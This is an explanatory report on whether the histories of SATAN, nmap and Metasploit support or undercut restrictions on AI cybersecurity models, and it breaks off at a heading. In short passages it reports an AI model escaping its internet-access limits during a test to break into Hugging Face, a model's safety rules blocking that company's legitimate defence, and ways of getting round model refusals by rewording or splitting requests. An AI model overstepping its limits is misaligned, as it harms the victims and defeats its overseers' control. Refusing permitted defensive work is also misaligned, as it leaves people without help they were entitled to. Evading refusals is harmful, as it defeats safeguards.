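# What the History of nmap and Metasploit Says About Restricting AI Models for Cybersecurity

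## The argument from nmap and Metasploit, and the terms it uses

Software that finds weaknesses in computer systems helps both the people who defend those systems and the people who break into them. Two well-known examples are nmap, which lists the machines and services that answer on a network, and Metasploit, which holds a library of ready-made attacks and runs them against a target the user picks. Both are free, and anyone has been able to download nmap since 1997 and Metasploit since 2003. Students, security staff and criminals all use them.

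By 2026 AI models could do much of the same work, and limits on who could use them followed. In April the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds software flaws and writes attacks on them. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the company judged it too dangerous for the public and gave it to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* reports that dozens of security experts and executives then signed an open letter against the order.

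People who object to restricting AI models for cybersecurity often appeal to history. They point out that experts gave the same warnings about earlier security tools, that the tools came out anyway, and that the internet survived. To judge that argument, readers need to know a few technical terms and roughly what the older tools do.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose thousands of medical clinics run the same appointment-booking program on their websites, and patients can use it to upload referral letters. The programmers meant it to accept only documents, but they never wrote the code to check that an uploaded file is one. Each clinic's server will run any program that a visitor uploads and then opens in a browser, so a stranger can give the server commands.

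The missing check is a vulnerability. In *Vulnerability*, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US body that handles reports of software flaws, defines the term as any conditions or behaviours that let someone violate a security policy, whether or not anyone wrote the policy down. Programming errors are only one source, so a clinic that left the factory password on its server would have a vulnerability too.

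An exploit is code or a method that uses a vulnerability. Here it could be a short script that uploads a small program and opens its address. The script is a proof of concept if a researcher writes it only to show that the flaw is real and the uploaded program just prints a line of text. Replacing that program with a harmful one turns the script into a weapon, which may take minutes.

The maker's repair, called a patch, protects nobody until the clinics install it, and installing it is slow. Jason Haddix lists some of the steps in *Security in a post-Mythos world*, published in his offensive security newsletter, Executive Offense: someone must find out who is responsible for the software, locate every machine that runs it, and make sure that the patch breaks nothing else. Meanwhile, an attacker can compare the old version with the new one and see what changed. A flaw that is known but not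 yet widely patched is called an N-day. A zero-day is a flaw with no patch because the maker does not yet know about it.

A researcher who finds the upload flaw has to decide whom to tell. Under full disclosure, as CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes it, the researcher publishes everything at once, including the proof of concept, so that customers know of the danger and can press the maker to act. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the maker first and the two agree on when to publish. CERT/CC notes that they typically leave out critical details, such as the proof of concept, to slow down anyone who wants to build an exploit.

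### What each tool does

A port scanner such as nmap sends messages to a range of network addresses and records which machines answer and what services they offer. If it were run on a clinic's network, it would show that the clinic has a web server. A vulnerability scanner such as Nessus would also work out which version of the clinic's booking program the server runs and check it against a list of versions with known flaws. This kind of scanning normally doesn't involve breaking in.

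Metasploit is an exploit framework, a tool that stores attacks written in a common form. Once someone has written the upload attack for it, a user can enter a clinic's address, choose what should happen after the attack succeeds, and run it without having to understand the flaw. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) says that Metasploit opened exploits to many more people, but that its effects stayed bounded because the set of attacks was fixed and a human chose each target.

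Once inside, an intruder wants to keep access and reach something valuable. Post-exploitation tools help with both, and the best known is the commercial product Cobalt Strike. These tools leave a small program on the captured server that sends back information and runs the operator's commands. The operator can then collect passwords and move on to the machine that holds the patient records.

Fuzzers are part of the same history. A fuzzer feeds a program millions of random inputs and checks for crashes, so it can find flaws that nobody has recorded.

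An AI model has no single function of this sort. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model was tested at Anthropic. The testers placed it in an isolated environment with a program and its source code, and gave it a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check suspected flaws, and returned either a statement that it had found nothing or a bug report with a working proof of concept. An agent is a model that is connected to tools and works through many steps without a person approving each one, as Mythos Preview did here. Mythos Preview is also a closed model, meaning that users reach it only through its maker's service, where the maker can log requests, refuse them and cut people off. With an open-weight model, anyone with the hardware can download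 the trained parameters and run them privately.

### Permission, and why defenders attack

In a penetration test, an organisation pays a tester to try to find and exploit real vulnerabilities in its systems. The tester may use the same commands as a criminal, but the work is legal because the owner has given permission. The parties agree on limits beforehand and write them down in a document that NIST (2008), the US standards institute, calls the rules of engagement. A clinic's rules might allow attacks on the web server between midnight and 6 a.m. and forbid any contact with patient records.

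Nobody can sort tools like nmap and Metasploit into good and bad ones by inspecting them. *Navigating Dual-Use*, a paper on refusal policy from the AI security company Irregular, argues that defenders and attackers both use Metasploit regularly, and that only the operator's intention decides whether the result is harmful. The usual term for such tools is dual-use, meaning that the same function serves both defence and attack.

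Repairing a flaw also depends on attacking skill, though less obviously. Suppose the booking program's maker issues a patch that rejects files whose names end in ".php", a common type of program on web servers. To learn whether the patch works, a defender has to try what an attacker would try next, such as the same ending in capital letters or a program disguised as a document.

Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, bases her objection to the June order on this point. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she describes the research behind the order. Fable 5 refused to review flawed code for security issues but complied when researchers asked it to fix the code. With several manual steps, they turned the output into scripts that test the patches. Moussouris calls this the loop of finding, fixing and testing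 that defenders run every day, and she argues that removing this ability would make the model worse at repairs. Her opponents would have trouble denying the technical premise, since Carlini and colleagues report that the same improvements made Mythos Preview better at both patching and exploiting.

Defenders also need working exploits to test whether their alarms go off. In SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7 defends publishing exploit code for this reason. He acknowledges that public code makes attacks more likely, because unskilled people can run exploits they could not have written. He opens with the example of a flaw called React2Shell. In December 2025, attackers used a public proof of concept for it to target more than 50 organisations within hours.

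### The argument in premises

A compact statement of the historical case comes from Joshua Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*. Saxe, who has worked in the security industry for many years, names the fight over encryption in the 1990s, then Metasploit, fuzzing and Kali Linux, a free operating system that comes loaded with security tools. Each time people raised the same fear, he writes, and each time the view that dual-use tools benefit defenders won because it was correct. Others reach for nmap, which an essay from IBM lists among the projects that shaped how security people see hacking. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

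1. The earlier tools were dual-use.
2. Experts predicted serious harm from their release.
3. The harm did not come, or defenders gained more than attackers did.
4. Where restrictions existed, they mostly burdened defenders.
5. AI models are like the earlier tools in the respects that matter.

Therefore restricting AI models is a mistake.

Premises 1 to 4 are historical, so evidence about past cases can count for or against them. Premise 5 compares those cases with a new one, so even a complete record of the 1990s and 2000s would not settle it.

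Hardly anyone disputes that the tools were dual-use, and the predictions of harm are on record. They include warnings about SATAN, a 1995 network scanner that Pessimists Archive's *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* compares to Mythos. Premise 3 is harder to establish because it combines two claims that need different evidence. If attackers used a tool heavily, the claim that "the harm did not come" is false, but defenders may still have gained more than attackers did. For example, Carlini and colleagues recall the worry that large-scale fuzzing would help attackers find flaws faster. They say that it did, but that fuzzers have since become a critical part of defence. Showing that defenders gained more requires an estimate of the gains on both sides, which is hard to make because attackers do not publish theirs.

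Nmap and Metasploit, the two tools most often cited, cannot support premise 4, because no one stopped their release and so neither case shows what harm a restriction would have done. The evidence has to come from controls that governments and companies did impose. Saxe cites the encryption rules. Moussouris cites the export controls on "intrusion software" that a group of governments agreed on in 2013. She says their wording was so broad that it covered reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks.

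Most of the present disagreement is over premise 5. Some practitioners, such as Elze (2026) in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, argue that AI only speeds up an old trend. Happe and colleagues think that agents differ in kind, because their behaviour, impact and users all become hard to bound at once. Haddix would have preferred a wider release of Mythos, but he also sees it as a break with the past because it finds zero-days on demand, while Metasploit packaged exploits that people already knew. Fuzzers also find unknown flaws, which makes that contrast less sharp. But a fuzzer produces a crash, and a skilled person must still work out whether an attacker could use it, whereas Mythos Preview also wrote exploits.

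Saxe's different reply is that attackers could already get into most networks when they chose to, so more zero-days give them little they lacked. He also sees no surge in breaches since AI tools arrived. But few people had access to Mythos when he was writing, so the lack of a surge is better evidence about the weaker models in circulation than about a general release of the strongest.

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic accept much of the history. They write that most security tools have helped defenders more than attackers, and they expect the same of language models eventually. But they warn that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release models carelessly. On this view, a restriction gives defenders time to patch, and it could be justified for some months even if every historical premise is true.

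The conclusion is also compatible with some controls. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), Saxe asks for wide access to closed models together with monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response, none of which came with nmap. He also accepts that evidence might one day justify locking a model down.

### Kinds of restriction, and five questions to ask of each

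"Restriction" covers measures that have little in common beyond their purpose.

| Restriction | Who imposes it | How it works | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | A legislature | Punishes people who make, supply or obtain certain tools for unlawful use | Britain, Germany, the United States |
| Export licence | A government | Requires permission before a tool goes to foreigners | Encryption, intrusion software, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
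| Vetting of buyers | The seller | Limits supply to customers whom the seller has checked | Cobalt Strike, Mythos Preview |
| Removal by a platform | A website that hosts code | Takes published code offline | GitHub |
| Refusal by a model | The model's maker | Makes the model decline certain requests | Fable 5 |

An AI model can refuse a request, which the older tools cannot do; Metasploit, for example, runs whatever its user selects. Irregular describes a range of responses, from allowing a request, to allowing it with monitoring or after an identity check, to refusing it outright. It warns that any policy will block some honest users and let some dishonest ones through. A user can also hide a purpose through wording alone. If a model refuses to write a port scanner, the user can ask for a loop that counts through numbers, then for code that connects to one port, and combine the two.

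These cases differ widely, so this report compares them by asking the same five questions of each: what the restriction covered, who imposed it, what people predicted from the tool or from the limit on it, what happened, and who was worse off as a result. No restriction covered nmap or Metasploit, so they serve as the cases of free release with which the others are compared. The fourth question is the easiest to misuse, because a quiet decade afterward does not show that a release was harmless or that a ban worked.

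Restrictions can harm people they were not meant to affect. During a security test in 2026, an OpenAI model got past its limits on internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brian Williamson, a policy consultant writing for CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, writes that Hugging Face then turned to a commercial AI model for help with its defence, that the model's safety rules blocked the work, and that the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model it could run on its own machines. A victim without the staff or hardware to run a large model itself would have had to wait for the seller to make an exception.

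## SATAN and nmap: network scanners released to everyone

On 5 April 1995, the programmers Dan Farmer, in California, and Wietse Venema, in the Netherlands, released SATAN (Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks), a free vulnerability scanner, on the internet. Critics had spent weeks predicting disaster, and Farmer had already lost his job over the plan to release it. Nmap came out two years later, and most of the argument about it has been over whether people may scan machines they don't own.

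### What SATAN checked

A SATAN user entered the address of a machine or a whole network and chose a light, normal or heavy scan. *A Look at SATAN* (Fisher, 1995) explained these levels for CIAC, the US Department of Energy's computer incident team. A light scan listed the machines that answered and some of the services they offered. A normal scan also connected to services such as e-mail and file transfer to work out which operating system a machine ran and where it might be weak. A heavy scan also looked for specific known mistakes. SATAN then displayed the results in a web browser, with an explanation of each problem and directions for fixing it.

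CERT/CC (1995) examined a test version of SATAN before the release and listed about a dozen weaknesses that the program looked for, most of which CERT/CC had already warned about. Some were very simple. For instance, Unix machines kept a file naming other computers whose users could log in without a password. A plus sign in that file stood for every computer in the world, and Fisher noted that many systems shipped with the plus sign in place.

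The computer maker Silicon Graphics told its customers in *Release of SANTA/SATAN tool and SGI specifics* (1995) that the first version of SATAN reported such openings but did not exploit them. The company expected other people to write extensions that would.

SATAN was also not the first program of its kind. Christopher Klaus's Internet Security Scanner (ISS) had been available for several years in free and commercial versions, although Fisher thought the free one was limited and awkward to use. The Independent reported in 1995 that all the flaws on SATAN's list were already public, but that in practice only dedicated network administrators knew where to read about them. SATAN let its users check for these flaws without having to read about them first.

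### Why Farmer and Venema released it

Farmer had worked at CERT/CC in its early days and had seen reports of break-ins from all over the world, but he could find nobody who would explain how the intruders got in, he told Farrow (2014) in *Interview with Dan Farmer*. He moved to Sun Microsystems, where he could practise on thousands of company machines. Over one winter holiday, with permission, he broke into the workstations of the chief executive and all but one of Sun's 50 vice-presidents. In 1993 he and Venema published what they knew about attacks and defences in *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into It*, where they also mentioned that they were writing SATAN.

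Farmer and Venema justified giving SATAN to everyone by arguing that administrators were neglecting flaws they could easily fix. Farmer argued that SATAN would force administrators to act, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Technology & Telecommunications* column of 24 March 1995.

By then Farmer was working for Silicon Graphics. By his account, a vice-president and some lawyers called him in shortly before the release and told him to give SATAN only to the company's customers, turn it into a company product, drop it, or leave. He refused to change the plan and never went back. The Los Angeles Times reported that the company fired him after coming under considerable pressure to discipline him. Pessimists Archive, citing a computer magazine of the time, adds that the Justice Department had threatened to investigate the company. Sun rehired him within weeks, and the Los Angeles Times' *Technology*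 (1995) column reported that he had agreed not to work on SATAN on Sun's time or with its equipment.

Releasing SATAN only to customers might not have kept it from attackers, because Kevin Mitnick, then the world's best-known computer intruder, had already stolen a copy.

### The forecasts

The loudest critic was Donn Parker, a veteran security consultant, who wanted a slower, more controlled distribution. Parker said the internet was about to be "completely wrecked in a sea of information anarchy". Paul Cubbage, an analyst at the research firm Dataquest, compared the release to mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 random addresses. Farmer expected SATAN to do serious damage to some people, but thought the internet would be safer in the end. Joshua Quittner, a journalist at Time, predicted that the scare would turn out to be a false alarm, like the earlier one over the Michelangelo virus.

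The incident teams made narrower forecasts, which are easier to check. CERT/CC pointed out that the flaws SATAN looked for were not new, but that an easy, widely available way to find them raised the threat to any site that had not dealt with them. Fisher wrote that a system's safety would depend on who ran SATAN on it first. In both forecasts, the outcome depended on how quickly administrators acted.

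### What followed in 1995

People downloaded SATAN more than 10,000 times in its first few weeks, according to Pessimists Archive. Many of the people interested in it were not specialists. Venema told Computable, a Dutch trade magazine, that half the visitors to SATAN's information page asked whether it ran on a PC or a Mac, which he took as a sign that they were laymen.

The planned release prompted some defensive work in advance. In March, Roed (1995), writing from a US Defense Department address in *"SATAN" SECURITY SOFTWARE*, asked a security mailing list for fixes that would keep SATAN's users out. On release day, Silicon Graphics, which had just parted with Farmer, sent its customers instructions for closing each of the holes on its own machines. In May, CIAC passed on IBM's list of patches for every flaw that SATAN looked for in IBM's version of Unix. CIAC also wrote Courtney, a program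 that raised an alarm when someone ran a SATAN scan. SATAN itself needed a repair because version 1.0 could disclose a password. CERT/CC's *REVISED SATAN Vulnerability* told users not to visit outside web pages while running it.

Within days of the release, Klaus announced on a mailing list that the internet had survived. He doubted that intruders would bother with SATAN, because it was bulky and needed other software to run. In the same message he advertised a new version of his own scanner, ISS, which had more checks and needed no extra software. Ley, a member of a German incident team, disputed most of the technical points in a reply, *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE* (1995). He also asked who was supposed to use ISS if those drawbacks would put intruders off SATAN.

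In September 1995, CERT/CC's *CERT Summary CS-95:02* told administrators that intruders were scanning large ranges of addresses with ISS and using the results to break in. CERT/CC knew of many systems where intruders had gained "root" access (full control of the machine). The summary did not mention SATAN, but ISS was a public scanner of the same type. The break-ins were the kind of harm that critics had feared from SATAN, though on a much smaller scale.

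The overall numbers do not show a wave of attacks. *Security Incidents on the Internet* (Howard, 1998) reconstructed 4,299 incidents from 1989 to 1995 using CERT/CC's files. The yearly total grew by at least 41% every year until 1995, when it fell slightly. Howard estimated that a typical machine on the internet was involved in an incident at most about once in 45 years. Scanners appear in 2.6% of the incidents, or roughly 110. That count is low, but CERT/CC's staff recorded a tool of any kind in only 18% of incidents. Scanners also appear late in the files, so their share in 1995 was presumably higher.

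Richard Pethia, who managed CERT/CC, described a longer-term danger in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in June 1996. He said that automated tools let even technically naive intruders scan the internet for particular flaws, and that patches often went uninstalled because the work was too slow or too complicated for the staff responsible.

### Farmer's survey of 1996

In November and December 1996, Farmer checked whether administrators had acted. *Shall We Dust Moscow?* (Farmer, 1996) reports his survey of about 2,200 machines, most of them the web servers of banks, newspapers and other prominent organisations. He chose these from the Yahoo directory and drew a comparison group at random from a published list of internet hosts. He ran SATAN at a modest level, added some tests of his own and did not break into any of the machines.

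Farmer did not ask permission. He explains in *lucky ones* (1996), the chapter on choosing the sites, that few organisations would have agreed, and that those that did would have been confident or would have quickly fixed their problems first.

He graded the results by colour. "Red" meant that an intruder could get in by typing a few commands or running a widely published program. "Yellow" meant a less serious flaw, or signs of a red one that he could not confirm without a more intrusive test. A machine with both counted as red.

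| Type of site | Machines | Red | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 660 | 35.6% | 32.7% |
| Credit unions | 274 | 20.4% | 30.7% |
| US federal bodies | 47 | 38.3% | 23.4% |
| Newspapers | 312 | 38.8% | 30.8% |
| Sex sites | 451 | 25.5% | 40.6% |
| All chosen sites | 1,734 | 31.1% | 33.9% |
| Random group | 469 | 17.3% | 15.8% |

In *Conclusions and Recommendations* (1996), Farmer attributes the gap between the prominent sites and the random group to the prominent machines running too many services at once. He calls all his figures upper limits because he did not exploit the flaws to confirm them. Venema, who reviewed the data, told Garfinkel (1996) in *SATAN uncovers high risk of Web attack* that the figures were probably conservative because SATAN recognised only widely known problems. Both can be right, since some of the flaws Farmer counted may have been false alarms and other flaws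 certainly lay outside what he tested.

Hardly anyone noticed Farmer's scans. *Testing methodology* (1996), the chapter on how he ran the survey, records three e-mails in response. In the survey's *Footnotes* (1996), Farmer reprinted a message from one more administrator, who wrote to him after publication. The administrator had blocked Farmer's domain within ten minutes of the scan, but admitted that the machine had probably been vulnerable all along because of a very old mail program.

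Twenty months after SATAN's release, nearly a third of these prominent machines were open to anyone who could follow instructions. The release had not forced administrators in general to fix known flaws, though it may have helped. Farmer knew of no earlier survey of the kind, so there is no 1994 figure to compare with his, and the web was growing so fast that many of the machines may not have been online when SATAN appeared. Some of his tests also covered flaws that the 1995 version of SATAN did not check for.

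The survey also suggests that better defenses were not why the forecasts of disaster failed, since a third of prominent sites were wide open and a free program could find them. Farmer thought that intruders had so far been "generally benign", but he feared that this would change once there was money to steal. In 1996 there was little, because a bank's website was mostly an advertisement and a person who broke into it could not touch the accounts. In the famous break-ins of that year, intruders defaced the websites of the Justice Department and the CIA with swastikas, obscene pictures and the words "Central Stupidity Agency".

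### How nmap scans a port

Nmap, which a programmer known as Fyodor published in 1997, starts from a more basic question than SATAN did: what is switched on? A computer on the internet has 65,536 numbered ports for ordinary connections, and each service listens on one or more of them. Websites usually use port 80 or 443. A scan of the clinic server from the previous section would run like this:

1. Nmap sends the server a short message asking to open a connection on port 80.
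2. If a program is listening there, the server agrees, and nmap marks the port as open. If nothing is listening, the server refuses, and nmap marks it as closed. If no reply comes, a firewall has probably thrown the message away.
3. Nmap can then complete the connection and hang up, or break off before completing it. Breaking off is quieter, since the operating system handles the exchange and the web server program rarely notices.
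4. Nmap repeats this for the other ports on the user's list.
5. If the user wants more, nmap questions each open service to learn its version, and infers the operating system from details of the replies.

The scan results show an attacker which services to attack and an administrator which ones to turn off or update. In 1995, CERT/CC and Silicon Graphics had mostly advised disabling services that nobody needed, which an administrator can do only after finding out what is running.

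Nmap became an ordinary tool for this work. In *Legal Issues*, a chapter of the Nmap handbook, Fyodor writes that equipment makers test their devices with Nmap before shipping them, and that other companies can buy a licence to build it into their products. He scanned millions of machines while writing the handbook and received fewer than ten complaints.

### Three scans in court

A few complaints have gone much further. Scott Moulton had a contract to maintain the 911 phone system of Cherokee County, Georgia. In December 1999 he was due to connect a local police department to it and worried that the link might expose the 911 centre, so he scanned the networks involved. The scan included a county web server that belonged to a competitor, VC3. When VC3 asked what he was doing, Moulton said he worked for the 911 centre and was testing its security. VC3 went to the police. Moulton lost the contract,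 and officers arrested him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking.

Moulton sued VC3 for defamation, and VC3 countersued under the same federal act and a Georgia computer law. The part of the act at issue applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and so causes damage. VC3 claimed the time its staff had spent investigating the scan as damage. In November 2000, in *Moulton v. VC3*, the federal district court in northern Georgia held that the cost of investigating a scan was not damage under the act, and that Moulton's scan had not accessed VC3's network. The court ruled that his unauthorised port scan and a related speed test broke neither law.

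The criminal charges continued after the ruling. While they were pending, Moulton (2001) told other nmap users in *nmap illegal to use?* that the defence was extremely costly. By the time prosecutors dropped the case, he had six-figure legal bills. Winning gives little protection to someone who runs a small business when the defence is that expensive.

The ruling is also narrower than its reputation suggests. A district court's decision does not bind other courts, and Nmap's handbook warns that the result might have been different if VC3's server had crashed and the company could have shown $5,000 of damage. Ethan Preston, a lawyer whose article Fyodor excerpted in the same mailing-list discussion, thought many state laws defined "access" so broadly that they could cover a port scan, or even a ping, the simplest test of whether a machine is online.

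Courts abroad have both convicted and acquitted people for scanning. A Finnish court convicted a 17-year-old of attempted computer intrusion for port scanning a bank, and ordered him to pay the bank's investigation expenses, a kind of expense that the Georgia court refused to treat as damage. In Israel, Avi Mizrahi was charged for running a vulnerability scan, a more thorough test than Moulton's, against the website of the Mossad, the country's foreign intelligence service. Judge Abraham Tennenbaum acquitted him in early 2004 and wrote that people who check websites for weaknesses, without malice and without doing damage, act in the public good.

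### Permission to scan

The three courts disagreed about unauthorised scanning, but each judged what the defendant had done to a particular machine, and none of the cases depended on his having a scanner. Internet providers made a similar distinction. Comcast, a large American provider, let customers scan their own home networks, or any network whose owner had authorised it, and banned all other scanning. Fyodor himself advises getting written permission first.

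This became the working norm for scanners. People may have the program, but they are responsible for what they scan with it. Britain and Germany later passed laws against hacking tools, and those laws conflict with the norm. The norm is loosely enforced, as Fyodor's handful of complaints suggests, and whether someone had permission to scan tends to matter only after somebody objects.

People who write scanners have been less sure of their legal position than people who keep a copy. Fyodor (2003), in *Valuable papers on the legality of port scanning and exploit code*, worried about an American ruling that denied free-speech protection to a program for recording sports bets. The program had legal and illegal uses, and the court apparently denied it protection because of how the seller had marketed it. Preston advised him that the safest course was to publish on the internet without any dealings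 with the users.

Ordinary users have absorbed the norm, but with a good deal of confusion. In *Just a tool, until you stab someone with it*, Hrle, Milad and colleagues (2024) collected 36 Reddit discussions from 2015 to 2023 about whether port scanning is legal. They identified 414 pieces of advice in the replies, 200 of them about the law. About a fifth of the legal advice was that scanning is simply legal, and about another fifth was that it is simply illegal. Most of the rest was that it depends, usually on permission. Of the advice about the chance of prosecution, 68% was that it was unlikely.

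Many users compared scanning to actions around buildings, and their conclusions depended on the action they chose. Those who thought scanning was legal compared it to ringing a doorbell or walking down a street to see which windows have curtains, while those who thought it illegal compared it to jiggling a doorknob. (Garfinkel had used the doorknob comparison in 1996, while reporting that most experts thought Farmer's survey was lawful.) As authority, users linked to the nmap makers' own legal page 17 times and to a copy of the US statute three times. Over a third of the discussions began with someone who had already run a scan, and many of these people were frightened. The sample is small and probably leans towards beginners, but beginners are the users most likely to be put off learning by an unclear law.

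### Was the panic over SATAN unfounded?

Parker's forecast was wrong. A month after the release, he conceded to the Los Angeles Times that the disaster had not arrived, but suggested it was only a matter of time. SATAN never wrecked the internet, so the case supports the claim that experts can badly overestimate a tool.

CERT/CC's September report describes intruders taking full control of many systems with the help of a public scanner, ISS. No comparable report ties break-ins to SATAN by name. Intruders may have preferred ISS, or victims may have been unable to tell which program had scanned them. CERT/CC had predicted that easy scanning would raise the threat to sites that had not fixed known flaws, which is consistent with what happened with ISS.

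It is harder to say whether defenders gained more than attackers. Defenders got instructions from Silicon Graphics and IBM, the Courtney alarm, and a great deal of publicity for a neglected subject. Grimes (2005) even says in *Network security* that few administrators thought about network security before SATAN. But Farmer found in his survey that the flaws were still widespread. SATAN most likely helped the administrators who were paying attention and left the others slightly more exposed, though nobody measured either effect. Holding it back would probably have achieved little, because ISS was already public and Mitnick already had a copy of SATAN.

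FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, sponsored the Pessimists Archive essay that compares SATAN with Mythos. The essay is more careful than people tend to be when they cite such stories. It acknowledges that the internet did not become as secure as SATAN's developers had hoped. It also notes that Mythos, unlike SATAN, can repair the flaws it finds, and it ends with the question of whether things are different this time.

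The comparison between SATAN and Mythos Preview is weakest on what each one finds. SATAN looked for about a dozen published flaws, and its authors announced the release weeks ahead, so a careful administrator could work through CERT/CC's list and fix nearly everything before the release on 5 April. Nobody can do that for the zero-days that Mythos Preview finds. Farmer's survey gives a rough idea of how much that matters, because he used SATAN to simulate the discovery of one new flaw in a widely used program. A flaw in every version of the mail program sendmail would have made another 9% of the prominent sites he surveyed vulnerable, and a flaw in a popular file-transfer program would have added another 24%. Installing the existing patches would not have protected these sites.

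## Metasploit: publishing working exploits, and what studies of attacks found

Metasploit can use weaknesses to break into systems, whereas SATAN and nmap only report them. HD Moore, a penetration tester, released version 1.0 in October 2003 with 11 working exploits, and it became the standard program of its kind. If free security tools do serious harm, it should be easier to see with Metasploit than with a scanner. Several groups of researchers have measured how attacks change after someone publishes a flaw or an exploit, but their figures do not separate Metasploit from other sources of exploit code.

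### A common format for exploits

In 2003 Moore worked on the testing team of a small security firm. The team depended on a large collection of scripts, some from the hacker underground, and had tried three times to sort and check them. Moore recalled in *Metasploit and Money* (2010) that his managers said there was no time to build anything better, so he began building a replacement for fun. He first imagined it as a game in which the target network was the map and the exploits were the weapons.

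Most published exploits were useless to a professional tester. Many exploits of the period sent a program more data than it had room for. The surplus spilled into neighbouring memory and made the machine run the attacker's instructions. This required an exact memory address, which differed between versions of the software. Exploit writers usually included only the address that worked on their own machine. They also didn't say how much room there was for the instructions or which characters the program would reject. A tester whose client ran a slightly different version had to rebuild the exploit in a laboratory.

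Metasploit divides an attack into parts that fit together in a standard way. An exploit module holds the code for one vulnerability, along with the facts that Moore found missing from public exploits. A payload is the program that runs on the target once the exploit has worked. The user also enters settings such as the target's address and software version. In the clinic example, the module would hold the upload trick, and the payload would be the program it delivers, whether harmless or harmful.

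Version 2.0, released in April 2004, had 19 exploits and 27 payloads. That made 513 possible pairs, though not all of them worked, since a payload written for Windows does not run on Solaris. Each new payload immediately improved every exploit it was compatible with. Within two months of joining the project, for example, a developer named Matt Miller had added one that let the user see and control the target's screen.

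The common format also meant that only one person had to understand each flaw. Newcomers could contribute modules, but the core developers largely rewrote each newcomer's first two or three before accepting them. Users received code that experienced people had checked, and mainly needed to know what software the target was running, which they could find out with a scanner. This saved testers hours of laboratory work and also helped criminals of modest skill.

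### Reception, and Moore's reasons

Most people ignored version 1.0, and those who responded generally told Moore it was a terrible idea or badly done. A programmer known as spoonm sent him a particularly nasty e-mail about the code and then became the project's second developer. After version 2.0, critics called it "a crappy script kiddie tool", meaning a tool for people who run others' attacks without understanding them. Experienced exploit writers assumed Moore had put a wrapper around existing exploits, but he said the team had rewritten all 19 from scratch.

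In a 2019 interview with Rapid7, which now owns Metasploit, Moore said that many people had considered the program unsafe and thought that using it should often be illegal. According to *Microsoft tried to get me fired weekly*, a podcast summary on the website of runZero, a company he founded, Microsoft called his employer every week to try to get him fired for releasing exploits. His wife at the time kept cash ready for bail during years of visits from the FBI. This is Moore's account alone. If it is accurate, the pressure backfired, because he says it made him determined to keep releasing zero-days until people found it normal.

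Moore told Assured's *Five Minutes With* (2025) that he started Metasploit because software makers were pressing for laws against publishing exploits and only rich companies could afford commercial testing tools. He wanted exploits to be "high-quality, trustworthy, free, and boring". He also built in ways to evade antivirus and intrusion-detection products, to show customers that some of these did not work as advertised. He thinks the phrase "responsible disclosure", an older name for coordinated disclosure, let makers of faulty products claim the moral high ground.

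Rapid7 bought Metasploit in October 2009. Moore mainly wanted the code to stay free, and the company agreed because it thought the open project had kept Metasploit alive. Metasploit had about 33,000 users at the time. A year or two later, 200,000 to 300,000 people were downloading it each month. Much of its audience therefore arrived after a conventional security company had bought it and the early arguments about whether it should exist were mostly over. Export rules later limited sales of Rapid7's paid editions, but the free framework remained available and now contains more than 2,000 exploits.

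### What each side expects from publication

Running a working exploit with a harmless payload can show whether a patch has worked. Vulnerability scanners often rely on version numbers instead, which can be misleading if, say, someone has restored an old file from a backup. Rapid7's McKee similarly argues for using exploits to test alarms. A working exploit also gives people who write detection signatures (patterns by which a security product recognises an attack) an example to work from.

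Publication can also put pressure on a maker that is slow to act. To apply that pressure, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for zero-days in widely used software, gives the maker 90 days to fix a bug and then publishes the details. Google (2015) reported that makers had fixed 85% of 154 Project Zero bugs within the deadline, and 95% of the 73 that the team had both filed and seen fixed since October 2014. By January 2020, the share fixed within the deadline was 97.7%, according to Security Magazine. The 2015 percentages are higher than they would be if they included bugs that nobody had fixed yet, and Google had no comparison group of makers without a deadline. Still, a known publication date gives a maker an obvious reason to finish by then.

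The case against publishing is that customers install patches slowly, and publication gives many more people the exploit in the meantime. Publication also helps some people and harms others. A large bank with its own testers can use a new Metasploit module the same afternoon, while a small clinic may not learn of the flaw until someone has exploited it.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, describe the attacker's side of this as a calculation. An attack is worth launching when

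K × (g × n × (1 − θ) − c) > C

Here K is the number of machines the attacker can try, n is the share of machines that have the flaw, and θ is the share of those machines whose owners have patched them. The attacker gains g from each success and spends c on each attempt. C is the one-off cost of writing or obtaining a working exploit.

Suppose an attacker can try 10,000 machines at a cent each, 5% of machines have the flaw, owners have patched a fifth of those, and each success brings in $10. The left side comes to $3,900. If C, the cost of writing the exploit, is $20,000, the attacker will leave the flaw alone. A free module in Metasploit reduces C to almost nothing, and the attack becomes profitable. It stops being profitable once owners have patched 98% of the vulnerable machines, because the expected gain per attempt is then a cent, the same as the cost.

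Publishing an exploit lowers C at once and, if supporters of the practice are right, makes θ rise faster. Publishing a patch has the same two effects, since an attacker can work out the flaw from the patch. The equation doesn't determine which effect is larger, so Arora and colleagues examined records of attacks.

### Fourteen honeypots

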